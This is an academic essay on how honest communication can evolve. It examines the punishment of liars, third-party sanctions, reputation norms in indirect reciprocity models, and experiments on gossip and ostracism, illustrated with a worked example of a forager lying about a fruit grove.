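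Disbelief can therefore deter only lies worth less than the future trust they destroy. For larger lies, someone has to impose a further loss.

### The cost of hitting back

The receiver loses little by disbelieving the forager. If he expects her to announce a full grove whatever its state, he loses nothing by ignoring her. Only if she would have told the truth from then on does he give up anything, namely news worth 0.6 units a day. Even then he takes no immediate risk, and he doesn't have to persuade anyone else to join him.

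The person deceived can inflict a larger loss on the liar by attacking her, refusing to share meat with her or demanding compensation. But she may fight back, and he may lose a useful partner. He still has a reason to take these risks, since a reputation for retaliating can protect him from later lies. He may also recover part of what he lost.

The biologist Marc Hauser's field experiments on rhesus macaques are an often-cited case of punished deception in animals. Monkeys that found food called on 45% of trials. Those that kept quiet and were caught with the food received significantly more aggression than those that had called. Silent females also ate less than females that called.

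A monkey that finds food and stays silent withholds information, but it doesn't tell its companions anything false. They can see it with the food, so they don't need to check a claim or remember who made it. The attackers may also get some of the food, so they can gain from the attack even if the finder doesn't learn to call next time. A campmate who punishes a false report about a fruit grove does have to check the claim and remember who made it, and there is no fruit to seize.

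Hauser's result is better evidence on the milder problem that Noble modelled, in which the finder would rather stay quiet. It suggests that an animal can end up worse off for concealing food, but it provides little evidence about whether animals would punish a call that sent them to an empty tree.

### When third parties join in

One victim's disbelief deters lying much less in a larger group. Suppose the forager speaks to each member of a ten-person camp in turn, one per day, and δ is 0.98 per day. If only the man she deceived stops believing her, she loses 0.4 units every tenth day. Discounted to the present, those losses total about 1.8 units, less than the 2 she gains by lying, so she lies. If all ten stop believing her, she loses 0.4 units every day, for a discounted total of 19.6.

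In 2015, Boyd and Sarah Mathew made this kind of argument about speech in *Third-party monitoring and sanctions aid the evolution of language*. A third party is someone who neither told the lie nor was deceived by it. When third parties watch for false statements and penalise them, honest communication that takes little effort can survive under a wider range of conditions than when each victim acts alone. If third parties find out in time, this answers Knight's objection that a liar can exploit one gullible victim after another.

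Third parties may also know things that the victim doesn't. A woman who passed the grove on the same morning as the forager can say whether it was already empty. In *Third Party Monitoring and the Evolution of Reciprocity* (2018), a talk about cooperation in general, Boyd considered partners who disagree about what one of them did. Forgiving strategies can repair their relationship only if such disagreements are rare, so Boyd proposed a strategy in which the partners ask a third party to arbitrate.

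An arbitrator improves the odds of telling a liar from an honest speaker who was unlucky. In the deterrence inequality, this raises d, the chance of detection, and lowers f, the chance that an honest speaker is penalized. An arbitrator can therefore deter lies without a heavier penalty.

### Why pay to punish someone else's liar?

Suppose the forager will deceive each of her ten campmates once unless one of them confronts her. Each victim would lose 1 unit, and whoever confronts her would lose 3. Confronting her would save the camp 10 units, but the campmate who does it would save only 1 of those units himself, so he would end up 2 units worse off.

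This is the second-order problem of who makes people punish liars. The camp could penalise members who fail to confront liars, but imposing that penalty would also take effort, and members could shirk that duty too. Punishing can be worthwhile if everyone already expects everyone else to punish shirkers, but this doesn't explain how the expectation arose.

Disbelief is mostly easy to explain, because a campmate who hears that the forager lied has a selfish reason to doubt her next announcement. Third parties' motives become hard to explain only when punishing her requires them to give something up.

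Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, offer one explanation. A person who punishes selfishness may lead others to trust him, and the benefits of their trust can outweigh what he loses by punishing. This works only if punishing is, on the whole, less of a burden for trustworthy people than for exploitative ones. Jordan and colleagues suggest that it might be, because people who do well by cooperating may receive more in return from the victims they defend, and they tend to have more partners, who can protect them from retaliation.

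Suppose half of all potential partners are trustworthy and half are exploitative. A trustworthy partner brings a gain of 3 and an exploitative one a loss of 6, so accepting a stranger loses 1.5 on average. Punishing is easy enough to be worthwhile for 40% of trustworthy people and 10% of exploitative ones. Four in five punishers are therefore trustworthy, and accepting a punisher gains 1.2 on average. Accepting someone who had the chance to punish and didn't loses 2.4 on average.

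Choosing only punishers as partners is worthwhile when two conditions hold. Both depend on R, the expected loss from exploitative partners divided by the expected gain from trustworthy ones. A low cost of punishing must be more than R times as common among trustworthy people as among exploitative ones, and a high cost must be more than 1/R times as common among exploitative people as among trustworthy ones. In the example, R is (0.5 × 6) / (0.5 × 3), or 2, so the two ratios must exceed 2 and 0.5. They are 4 and 1.5, so both conditions are met.

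Jordan and colleagues tested the idea with an online game in two stages. In the first stage, some participants could pay to punish a player who had refused to share money with someone else. In the second, another participant who knew what they had done decided how much money to entrust to them. The experimenters tripled that money, and the recipient decided how much to give back. In one version of the game, participants could show their character only by punishing, while in another they could also share money themselves.

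| Outcome | Could only punish | Could punish or help |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who punished | 41% | 30% |
| Extra share of money entrusted to punishers | 16 percentage points | 4 percentage points |
| Extra share returned by punishers | 8 percentage points | about 0 |

When punishing was the only way to show good character, punishers received more trust and deserved it. When people could also help, punishing revealed almost nothing about their trustworthiness. Helping was informative whether or not they could also punish. When punishing was impossible, participants entrusted helpers with 39 percentage points more than those who had refused to help, and helpers returned 25 points more.

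This is good evidence that people can benefit from punishing on others' behalf, but it also limits the explanation. A hunter in a small camp has plenty of opportunities to help, and sharing his meat would earn him more trust than denouncing a liar. He also needs an audience for the denunciation, and people who think the accused forager was honestly mistaken may see the hunter as a bully. Participants in the experiment punished selfishness rather than lying, so it tests why people punish more directly than whether punishment protects honest speech.

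### Experiments on punishing deception

Other experiments looked at punishment for the lie itself. In 2003 the economists Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness reported on a two-player game in which one player could announce an intended move without being bound by it. After both had moved, the other player could pay to reduce the first player's earnings. People were more willing to punish an unfavourable move if it followed a false announcement. They seem to have cared about the deception as well as the money it lost them.

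In 2010, the psychologist Yohsuke Ohtsubo and colleagues found that people who had not been deceived themselves would also give up money to punish dishonest players. This matters for Boyd and Mathew's argument, which depends on people other than the victim caring whether a statement was true.

Both results come from experiments that removed most of the difficulties of punishing a liar. The punisher knows that the statement was false and can safely impose a loss, whereas the campmates of a forager suspected of lying have to establish the facts and then go on living beside her. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* describes a wider set of experiments in 15 culturally diverse populations, and people in all of them showed some willingness to pay to punish. However, those games involved unequal divisions of money, and a person can make a miserly offer without lying.

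### Justice among the Mentawai

Field studies can show whether third parties punish when they bear the real consequences of doing so. Singh and Garfield (2022) studied the Mentawai of Siberut, an island off Sumatra, who grow sago, keep pigs and hunt. A Mentawai who steals a pig or commits adultery may owe the victim a payment called *tulou*. By custom, it should be worth twice what the victim lost. Part of it replaces the property, and the rest is a penalty.

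Singh conducted 199 interviews with 95 people and observed disputes, which produced 444 cases. Singh and Garfield judged 302 of these reliable enough to analyse. They did not count the victim's spouse and close relatives as third parties, because clan members often share in a payment.

Singh and Garfield found no case in which a third party punished an offender. Somebody paid *tulou* in 249 cases, and the demand always came from the victim or the victim's close family. Four offenders refused to pay, and the victims or their immediate families seized property from them. About 17% of offences led to no payment at all. Singh and Garfield also found no instance of people shunning a victim who had failed to demand payment, though they acknowledge that such indirect penalties are harder to detect.

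The double payment partly solves the problem of who should take on the burden of punishing, since the person who demands the penalty also receives it. A bystander who demanded it would go to the trouble but receive no pigs.

Third parties, often shamans or elders, also acted as mediators in 108 of the 217 cases with usable information. About three-quarters of the mediators without a government post came from outside both parties' clans. People called on mediators more often when the offence was serious.

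One dispute began when a man's deer trap killed a neighbour's cow. About 30 people came to watch the negotiation. The cow's owner demanded two cows, a chainsaw and many other goods. The mediators, who were local officials, made the penalty lighter by proposing to drop the chainsaw and one of the cows. The trapper had told the owner at once. When he pointed out during the negotiation that he hadn't hidden what he did, the owner answered that nobody could have hidden a dead cow.

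Singh and Garfield conclude that the payments serve mainly to repair relationships between the two sides. Consistent with this, the odds of a payment were a little over half as high within a clan as between clans, where a quarrel is more likely to end cooperation. But they acknowledge that the pattern could also arise because relatives are less willing to penalise each other.

Their conclusion may not extend to offences that harm a whole community. Mathew and Boyd found that among the Turkana, pastoralists in East Africa, third parties punished men who failed to do their part in warfare. A forager who lies to one man about fruit resembles a Mentawai pig thief, but a scout who lies about an approaching enemy endangers everyone, so third parties may have more reason to punish him.

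### Punishment across societies

A broader survey seems at first to contradict the Mentawai findings. In *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, a 2026 manuscript, Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues analysed descriptions of 60 largely non-industrial societies. At least two trained readers independently coded each of 3,961 passages. A society counted as having a type of punishment if at least two passages each contained evidence of it confirmed by two or more readers.

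By this standard, third parties punished offenders in an estimated 94% of the societies, and victims did so in 67%. Third parties most often acted for the community, and less often for their own kin or allies. Punishment on behalf of the community was more common in societies with specialised occupations and political offices, but it also occurred among hunter-gatherers. Among the Mbuti of the Congo Basin, for example, a whole camp might ridicule or ostracise an offender.

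The two studies counted different things. A sister who demanded payment for her brother would count as a third party in the survey, but as an aggrieved relative in the Mentawai study. The survey also included ridicule and exclusion, which are less likely to appear in a list of payments. Two passages are enough to show that a practice exists, even if victims deal with most offences themselves. Garfield and colleagues add that ethnographers may write about public punishments more often than private ones. The 94% figure therefore does not measure how likely a particular offender is to be punished by a third party.

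The anthropologist Polly Wiessner studied 333 court cases among the Enga of Papua New Guinea. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* reports that third parties often played important roles in these cases, but mainly to restore relationships.

Hardly any of this evidence is about lying alone. In the Mentawai study, a breakdown of the more common offences has no category for lying. The closest is four cases about gossip and reputation, and people could owe a payment for spreading malicious rumours. The survey of 60 societies combined all offences, and none of the 13 subject headings used to find passages was specifically about lying. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* covered 131 societies, but its questions were about adultery, religion, food, rape and cowardice in war.

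The Mentawai treat deceit as making other offences worse, so an offender who hid what he did owes a larger payment. Lies may often go unrecorded because people punish the theft or betrayal that the lie made possible. Similarly, a buyer who was lied to about a used car is angry mainly about the money he lost.

One Mentawai quarrel was about whether a man was telling the truth. He had sold a pig to his great-nephew, who later suspected that it had been stolen from him. The older man offered to deny the theft in a ritual that the Mentawai say kills liars, but said that if they both survived, they should have nothing more to do with each other. One of three unrelated men who had come to the house, an official, reminded the two that they were the only members of their clan in the community. The great-nephew dropped the matter without learning the truth, because he didn't want to lose his only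 local kinsman.

None of the visitors imposed a penalty, but all of them had heard the accusation, and the great-nephew had already voiced his suspicions in public. Singh and Garfield could not measure how such talk affected an offender's reputation. If the talk made other people warier of buying pigs from the older man, the lie could still have harmed him without anyone setting out to punish him.

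## How a bad name spreads and what it costs

If enough neighbours hesitate to buy the older Mentawai man's pigs, he loses a good deal of trade. Gossip can therefore cause a heavy loss even when each neighbour makes only a small decision in their own interest.

Theorists study this process as indirect reciprocity, in which people help those known to have helped others and refuse to help those known to have refused without good reason. Their models are about help rather than speech, so they don't apply directly to liars.

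### The donation game

Most of the models use the donation game, in which each encounter pairs a donor with a recipient. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* gives the standard payoffs, in which a donor who helps incurs a cost c and the recipient gains a larger benefit b. If the donor refuses, neither gains or loses anything. Because b is larger than c, everyone does better if everyone helps. But the two may never meet again, so the recipient may have no chance to return the favour.

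In 1998 the mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund worked out when reputation can solve this problem. Suppose each member of a camp is a donor once and a recipient once in every round. Donors help unless they know the recipient has refused to help others, and they know any given person's record with probability q. While everyone has a good record, each member earns b − c per round.

Now suppose one member never helps anybody. Partners who know his record refuse him, and the rest give him the benefit of the doubt, so he earns (1 − q)b. He does worse than the others when

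b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b.

Suppose receiving help is worth b = 3 units and giving it takes c = 1. Helping then earns more than refusing only if q, the chance of knowing a partner's record, exceeds one third. Helpers earn 2 units a round. Someone who never helps earns 2.4 if q is 0.2, but only 1.5 if q is 0.5. This is the earlier deterrence inequality with different letters, since the refuser gains c and loses b with probability q.

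Gossip can raise q above the threshold. Suppose that in a camp of ten, only the person refused and one onlooker know about the refusal. If the refuser's next partner is equally likely to be any of his nine campmates, then q, the chance that this partner knows, is 2/9, or about 0.22. If the two witnesses each tell two different people, six people know and q rises to 0.67. In a camp of 100, the same amount of gossip would raise q to only 0.06, so large groups need much more gossip or a written record.

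### Who deserves a bad name

The calculation assumed that everyone knew which refusals to hold against a person. A rule for deciding this is called a norm. *Tit for Tattling* (Odouard and Price, 2022) compares three norms, each of which gives the donor a new reputation after every act.

| What the donor did | Image scoring | Standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped someone good | good | good | good |
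| Refused someone good | bad | bad | bad |
| Helped someone bad | good | good | bad |
| Refused someone bad | bad | good | good |

Under image scoring, the norm that Nowak and Sigmund studied, people judge a donor only by whether she helped. A donor who turns away a known refuser saves 1 unit but gets a bad name, which her next potential helper will know about with probability q. Her expected loss is 3q, which is more than 1 whenever q is above one third. So the condition that makes a good name worth having also means she loses by refusing people who deserve to be refused. If everyone responds by helping refusers, refusers lose nothing by having a bad name.

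The other two norms avoid this by taking into account whom the donor refused. A donor who turns away a known refuser keeps her good name and also keeps what she would have given him. This explains why anyone would bother to punish, at least when punishing means withholding something. A donor in this game punishes by doing nothing, whereas the Mentawai victim had to go and demand his pigs.

Standing and stern judging differ over people who help everybody. Under standing, these people keep their good names, so they can grow in number by chance while there are no refusers around. Once they make up more than two thirds of the camp, a newcomer who never helps gains over 2 units from them alone, and refusing becomes worthwhile again even if everyone knows his record. Stern judging prevents this because anyone who helps a person with a bad name gets a bad name too. This only works if someone occasionally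 has a bad name, which is one reason Odouard and Price find that a few mistakes can make cooperation more stable.

The biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for successful norms. They let the verdict depend on the donor's act, the donor's previous reputation and the recipient's reputation. This allows 256 ways of judging and, with 16 rules for how to act, 4,096 combinations. Eight of these, now known as the leading eight, kept cooperation high and stable when people sometimes made mistakes.

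Under all eight norms, anyone who helps a good person earns a good name, even if they had a bad one before, and anyone who refuses to help a good person earns a bad name. A good person who refuses to help a bad one keeps her good name. The norms differ only in the name given to a good person who helps a bad one, and to a bad person who helps or refuses another bad one. The eight include standing and stern judging but not image scoring, because under image scoring a good person loses her good name by refusing to help a bad one.

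### When people disagree about who is bad

Norms that excuse justified refusals require onlookers to know the recipient's reputation as well as what the donor did. Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, point out that earlier models allowed for donors who did not know others' reputations, but not for incomplete information among the observers who assign those reputations.

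Ohtsuki and Iwasa had assumed that everyone shares the same opinion of each person. Without that assumption, one disagreement can lead to others. Suppose two onlookers disagree about whether a trapper is a good man, and they watch a woman refuse to help him. Under stern judging, the onlooker who thinks well of the trapper now thinks badly of the woman, and the other thinks well of her. If she had helped him, their verdicts would have been reversed. Either way, they end up disagreeing about her too, and later about anyone who helps or refuses her.

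How bad this gets is easy to work out. Let p be the share of opinions in the camp that are good, and suppose that each observer judges a person on a different occasion, so that their opinions are independent. An observer approves of a donor when the two of them agree about the recipient, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². If observers also get 2% of their verdicts wrong,

p = 0.02 + 0.96 × [p² + (1 − p)²].

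The only solution between 0 and 1 is p = 0.5. Someone who never helps then has a good name just as often as someone who follows the norm, so a good name gives no information about which of the two a person is.

In 2018, Christian Hilbe and colleagues studied opinions that are private and prone to error. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), they identified conditions under which the leading eight become unstable once observers disagree.

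Disagreement does less harm under some norms than others. Under the standing norm, helping always earns approval, so disagreement about the recipient matters only when the donor refuses. With the same 2% of errors, p settles at about 0.875, and people who never help have a good name with only 14% of the camp. They earn 0.42 units a round, compared with 1.75 for those who follow the norm. But people who help everybody earn 1.94, because they never make the justified refusals that others can mistake for selfish ones. They can therefore take over the camp, and then refusers can exploit them.

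### Talking it over, and looking twice

Gossip can reduce disagreement. In 2024, Mari Kawakatsu, Taylor Kessinger and Joshua Plotkin published a model, restated in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024), in which people observe donors privately and then exchange opinions before the next round. The model ranges from no gossip, where opinions stay private, to endless gossip, where everyone comes to share the same opinion of each person, with a critical duration of gossip in between.

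The camp that uses stern judging shows why. Suppose gossip consists of adopting someone else's opinion of a third person, so that it removes some disagreements without making opinions kinder or harsher on average. If s is the share of disagreements that survive, the equation becomes

p = 0.02 + 0.96 × [1 − 2p(1 − p)s].

The table shows what each type of person then earns per round, with b = 3 and c = 1.

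| Disagreements removed by gossip | Good opinions of those who follow the norm | Follows the norm | Never helps | Helps everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Half | 88% | 1.75 | 0.42 | 1.58 |
| All | 98% | 1.96 | 0.12 | 1.88 |

In this example, people who never help do worse than those who follow the norm once gossip removes only about 18% of disagreements. When it removes half, people who help everybody also do worse than those who follow the norm, so stern judging can be more secure than standing if people gossip enough.

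Whether reputation can keep out people who never help also depends on who gossips with whom. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) models a population divided into groups that gossip only among themselves. As the number of groups rises, reputations under stern judging quickly fall too low to keep these people out. The standing norm can keep them out however many groups there are. Stern judging can do so with more groups when people mostly deal with members of their own group.

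Gossip of this kind makes people agree, even on opinions that are wrong. When all the disagreements are gone, 2% of those who follow the norm still have a bad name they don't deserve, and the whole camp now believes it. This does little harm to cooperation in general, but it does a lot of harm to a forager whose honest report turned out to be wrong because birds had stripped the trees.

The other repair is to improve the opinions themselves. Sebastián Michel-Mata and colleagues showed in 2024 that people can come to agree about reputations without gossip if each of them judges others on several observations and tolerates some bad acts, a rule they summarised as "look twice, forgive once".

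In the camp, this means an observer watches a person on two occasions and thinks badly of her only if she looked bad on both. Even with private opinions and stern judging, more than 99.9% of opinions about people who follow the norm are good, while someone who never helps has a good name with about 4% of the camp. The tolerance is necessary, because if observers required both occasions to look good, only about 32% of opinions would be good, a lower share than if they watched only once.

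Theorists are still extending these models. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) considers costly punishment when knowledge of reputations is incomplete, *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) re-examines which norms survive errors, and *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) moves from pairs to groups. Other researchers have AI agents play the donation game and gossip about each other.

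### From refusing help to telling lies

In all these models, people who refuse to help are punished. The models apply to speech only if we count a lie as a refusal and a true report as help. The lies here are what *Evolution of honesty in higher-order social networks* (Kumar, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2021) calls black lies, which benefit the sender at the receiver's expense. The cost c is then what a speaker gives up by not lying, and the benefit b is the harm that her honesty spares the listener.

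The donation game doesn't always fit. By sending the man to an empty grove, the forager gains 2 units of berries and he loses 1 unit of effort. If she were honest, she would give up more than he would gain, but the donation game requires b to be larger than c. If her campmates' only response were to lie to her in turn, q would have to exceed 2, and a probability can't exceed 1.

Her campmates can make lying unprofitable only by withholding something worth more than a true report about fruit. Suppose they refuse her help worth 3 units, and she has n chances to receive help before her name recovers. Let d again be the chance that somebody detects the lie, and q the chance that a potential helper has heard about it. She does better by telling the truth if

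d × q × n × 3 > 2.

If d is 0.5 and she has only one such chance, even perfect gossip isn't enough, because her expected loss is 1.5. If she has four chances, q only needs to be above one third.

The models of help mostly take d for granted. Someone who asks for meat and doesn't get it knows at once that he was refused, but someone who is lied to thinks at first that he was helped. The liar's reputation may even improve until the listener reaches the grove and finds it empty. Somebody then has to establish that it was already empty when the liar spoke, and that she knew it.

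Gossip can't make up for a failure to establish this, because talk spreads undeserved accusations as widely as deserved ones.

The norms also have odd results when applied to statements. Under stern judging, telling the truth to a person with a bad name would be wrong, and under the standing norm, lying to that person would be excusable. A camp that followed either norm would contain many false statements, and people who overheard one would have to know whom it was meant for. It makes more sense for people to keep telling the truth to a liar but refuse to believe her or share food with her.

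Forgiving one bad act in two protects honest people from bad luck, but it also lets a patient liar get away with the one lie that matters to her. If a forager was honest about her finds until she came across a bees' nest, then lied about it and ate the honey, a tolerant camp would still think well of her.

### Does gossip pass on the record?

To test whether real people use gossip as the models assume, Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues (2007), in *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity*, had students play a version of the donation game in 14 groups of nine. According to Live Science's *Study*, a donor who helped gave up 1.25 euros and the recipient got 2 euros. With these payoffs, the chance of knowing a partner's record would have to exceed 0.625 in Nowak and Sigmund's terms.

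In some rounds, donors saw six of their partner's past decisions, while in others they saw only a short comment by another student who had seen those decisions. Sommerfeld (2008) reports in the dissertation *Behaviour from an Evolutionary Point of View* that students wrote more favourable comments about people who had helped more often, and that readers mostly understood the comments as intended.

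Even so, much of the information got lost. When donors saw the record itself, the fitted rate of helping rose from 27% for partners who had never helped to 79% for partners who had always helped. When they saw only a comment, it rose from 48% to 60%, and the trend was not statistically significant. Replacing the record with a single comment therefore removed most of the advantage of having been generous. By these estimates, helpers would recoup what they gave up in each act of help after about seven later encounters with people who knew the record, but only after about 30 with people who had read a comment. The estimate of 30 is very rough because the true slope might be zero.

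The best-known result comes from rounds in which donors saw the full record and a comment the experimenters had written. The comment was supposedly about the same decisions, so it added no information, and Sommerfeld's team had predicted that donors would ignore it. Instead, 75% helped after a favourable comment and 50% after an unfavourable one, compared with 62% when there was no comment.

This makes gossip look dangerous, because a false comment could lead even people who know the truth to refuse help to an innocent person. But the students' response may have been partly sensible. Outside the laboratory, a person's reputation with others affects whether it is wise to help him, and a comment is evidence about that reputation even if it is wrong about his conduct. The experiment can't show whether the students were following a habit of weighing reputation or were just gullible.

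In other rounds, donors read a comment about their partner and another about the person who wrote it. Unfavourable remarks about the writer made no detectable difference, although the experiment was large enough to detect an effect as big as the one in the earlier rounds. The researchers suggest that the students may have had too much to take in, or may not have connected generosity with truthfulness. If people judge generosity and honesty separately, evidence that gossip punishes meanness is weaker evidence that it punishes lying.

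In *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness*, Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski (2008) tested whether several gossip comments work better than one. They recruited 132 students in 11 groups of 12. Each student unknowingly met the same partner three times, once seeing the partner's six past decisions, once a single comment and once three comments by different people.

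| What the donor saw | Rise in helping for each extra time the partner had helped | Variation explained by the partner's record |
|---|---|---|
| Six past decisions | 8.6 percentage points | 46% |
| One comment | 9.8 percentage points | 61% |
| Three comments | 13.5 percentage points | 98% |

Donors distinguished generous partners from mean ones more sharply when they read three comments than when they saw the record itself. A comment includes a verdict as well as facts, which may have made the decision easier. When the experimenters supplied a mixture of favourable and unfavourable comments, donors tended to follow the majority, so a lone false comment had little effect. Reading several comments has a benefit similar to that of looking twice in the models, except that other people do the looking.

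The two experiments gave different estimates of how well a single comment works. Each additional act of help raised later helping by about 2 points in the first and by nearly 10 in the second. Both estimates come from lines fitted to only six or seven data points, so neither is precise. It seems safer to conclude that several independent comments convey a person's record well than to rely on either estimate for a single comment.

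### Gossip with and without exclusion

Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, studied how people use the gossip they receive. They had 216 participants play a public-goods game in groups of four. In each round, every player received 10 points and could put any number of them into a common fund. The experimenters doubled the fund and divided it equally, so a player got back only half a point for each point she put in. Players joined a new group each round, and no two met twice in the same game.

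Everyone played three versions of the game, with six rounds of each. The basic version had no gossip or voting. In the gossip version, players could send a note about one member of their group to that person's next partners. In the third version, the next partners could also vote to exclude someone before the round began, and anyone with two votes against them had to sit out and earned nothing.

| Version | Average contribution out of 60 points | First-round contribution out of 10 | Trend over six rounds |
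|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 17.5 | 4.9 | falling |
| Gossip | 29.8 | 6.0 | falling |
| Gossip and exclusion | 42.9 | 6.8 | rising |

These differences are large, and the last figure is high even though it counts excluded players as contributing nothing. Players gave more in the first round, before anyone could receive a note about them, so the prospect of gossip was enough to change their behaviour. They used more than 80% of their chances to gossip, mostly to write about people who had contributed less than the rest of their group.

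Gossip alone didn't stop the decline. One likely reason is that players who read a bad note about someone couldn't respond to that person alone. A donor in the donation game can refuse one person and help the next, but a player who holds back points from a common fund to avoid enriching a free rider also deprives the two others. Feinberg and colleagues suggest that such notes may even have made readers give less, for fear of being exploited. Exclusion let them act on the notes without hurting anyone else.

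Exclusion also seemed to make people contribute more. On average, excluded players contributed 2.9 points more in the round after they came back than in the round before they were excluded, while other players increased their contributions by 0.3 points over the same period. Groups lost earnings at first because excluded players contributed nothing, but by the sixth round groups in this version earned more than those in the other two.

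If a liar's campmates hear about her lie but still have to share a common store with her, the news may mostly make them warier and less generous. If they can leave her out of the next hunt, they have a way to punish her.

### Gossip against fines

Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016), in *Gossip Versus Punishment*, compared gossip with costly punishment. They assigned 265 online participants to four versions of a four-round public-goods game, in which players could gossip, punish, do both or do neither. Punishing meant giving up 1 point to take 3 points from another player. Players could not exclude one another.

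| Average outcome | Gossip impossible | Gossip possible | Punishment impossible | Punishment possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution per round, out of 10 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Total earnings in points | 55.9 | 64.3 | 65.0 | 55.2 |

Gossip raised contributions by about 1 point per round, an effect that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). Punishment had a smaller effect that was not significant (p = 0.23), although it seemed to help a little in the last two rounds. The effects on earnings were much clearer, with players earning more when they could gossip and less when they could punish.

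Gossip did better in the comparison partly because of the experiment's design. Every act of punishment destroyed 4 points and every note was free, so punishment reduced earnings unless it raised contributions substantially. In a real camp, gossip takes time and may provoke retaliation from its target. Four rounds may also have been too few to show the benefits of punishment, since Wu and colleagues cite evidence that it can become more worthwhile when people interact for longer.

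Gossip added about 2 points per round in Feinberg and colleagues' experiment, roughly twice as much as in this one. Their players started out contributing much less, so they had more room to improve. They also played all the versions in turn, which may have drawn their attention to the differences. Another weakness of the online experiment is that the experimenters had to stand in for participants who failed to log in or dropped out, though including the experimenters' moves in the analysis didn't change the results.

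Afterwards, everyone played two rounds of a trust game in which nobody could gossip or punish. Players who had earlier been able to gossip entrusted 7.9 of their 10 points to a new partner, compared with 6.4 for the others. They also returned 40% of what partners entrusted to them, compared with 32%. So the effect of gossip briefly outlasted the opportunity to gossip, while earlier punishment made no detectable difference.

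All these experiments measured generosity, and the computer recorded each player's contribution as a number. Nobody had to work out whether a free rider had meant to be selfish. The people who wrote the comments and notes also had little to gain by lying. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*, according to the title of a later study, and a rival who wants the forager's berry patch has a selfish motive for talking about her.

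## What keeps the gossip itself honest

Suppose a rival falsely tells the camp that the forager sent a man to an empty grove. If the camp believes the rival, he may get her berry patch. Gossip is cheap talk too, so nothing about telling the lie deters him. If the camp relies on gossip to punish lies, it also needs a way to punish false gossip. Gossip about the gossipers might work, but that could be false as well, and so on without end.

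Most models of indirect reciprocity avoid this regress by assuming that reports are true. Odouard and Price let people choose both whether to help and what to say about each other, and looked for conditions under which helping and honest reporting would both last.

### When reports never affect the reporter

Odouard and Price's first model adds reports to the donation game. In each round, everyone meets a new partner, sees a mark that somebody gave the partner earlier, and decides whether to help. The two then give each other new marks, either 0 or 1, which replace the old ones. They compare this to writing a digit on your partner's forehead for the next partner to see. A 1 means "good" only if people use it that way.

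Suppose the whole camp follows stern judging, helping people marked 1 and refusing people marked 0. From the second round on, everyone has a 1 and everyone helps. Someone who never helps soon gets a 0 and earns nothing.

However, the camp can't keep out people who make false reports. A woman's earnings depend on whether she helps and whether her partner helps her, and her partner decides by looking at the mark somebody else wrote on the woman's forehead. Her own reports affect only what happens to other people, so if she gives everyone a 1 whatever they did, she earns exactly as much as a truthful reporter. False reporters like her can become common by chance, and people who refuse to help then keep their good names.

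The other weakness is that some traits stay hidden, as with people who help everybody under the standing norm. While nobody is marked 0, people who would help a known refuser, or report a refusal as a good deed, earn the same as everyone else, so they can spread by chance.

### Rating people on their reports

The second model adds observers. In each round, a person is an observer with probability p and otherwise plays the donation game. An observer watches one other person, who may be a player or another observer, and sees the events behind that person's report. She gives the person a 1 if she would have given the same mark, and a 0 otherwise. This replaces the person's previous mark. Someone who keeps quiet when she has something to report also gets a 0.

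The camp then punishes someone who makes a false report the same way it already punishes someone who refuses to help, by refusing to help them next time.

Observers can also have observers, so a false rating is as risky as a false report. The model deals with the regress without a final judge whom everybody must trust, because at every level someone else may be watching. Odouard and Price added this feature after two reviewers objected that the observers in an earlier version were a *deus ex machina*. If p is 0.1, only one observer in ten has an observer of her own, so the chains are short.

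Occasional mistakes solve the problem of hidden traits, because everyone eventually deals with somebody marked 0, and those who treat or report that person wrongly end up worse off.

### What a false report costs

The expected loss from one false report is

p × [(1 − p)k / (1 − p(1 − p)k)] × (1 − 2ε′)β.

In Odouard and Price's notation, β is the benefit of receiving help (b in the donation game), γ is the cost of giving it (c), and k is the discount factor for one round (δ earlier). p is both the chance of being an observer and the chance of having one. ε′ is the chance that a mistake reverses the response a person's conduct should bring. If people act wrongly with probability ε and give the wrong mark with probability δ, then ε′ = ε + δ − 2εδ, because two mistakes cancel out.

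This example uses p = 0.1, k = 0.95, ε′ = 0.05, β = 3 and γ = 1. The first p is the chance that anyone observes the false report. The expression in square brackets accounts for the wait before a bad mark does harm. With probability 0.9, the liar is a player in the next round and takes the loss then, at 0.95 of its full value. Otherwise she is an observer, and her mark lasts another round if nobody observes her. Summing over all possible waits gives 0.855 / (1 − 0.0855), or about 0.935.

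The last factor is the value of the help she loses. People who deserve a good mark get help 95% of the time, compared with 5% for those who deserve a bad one. That difference is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units. A false report therefore loses her 0.1 × 0.935 × 2.7, or about 0.25 units.

A person loses more by refusing to help someone with a good name. Her partner marks her for refusing, and that mark stands unless an observer replaces it, so the first factor is 0.9 instead of 0.1. She also saves γ, so her net loss is 0.9 × 0.935 × 2.7 − 1, or about 1.27 units.

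In the model, a loss of 0.25 is enough to keep reports honest because, as Odouard and Price write, there is "no benefit to smearing or praising untruthfully". People's success depends on their own reputations, not on anyone else's.

Gossip is harder to trust when people compete. In *Competitive gossip*, Hess and Hagen (2021) suggest that gossip may have evolved as a way to compete for resources, since people with better reputations often get more of them. If two people want the same berry patch, each can gain by damaging the other's reputation.

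Suppose the rival would gain 2 units by slandering the forager. An expected loss of 0.25 won't stop him, and adding observers doesn't help enough, as these figures from Odouard and Price's formulas show.

| Chance of having an observer (p) | Loss from a false report | Net loss from refusing to help |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.54 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.27 |
| 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
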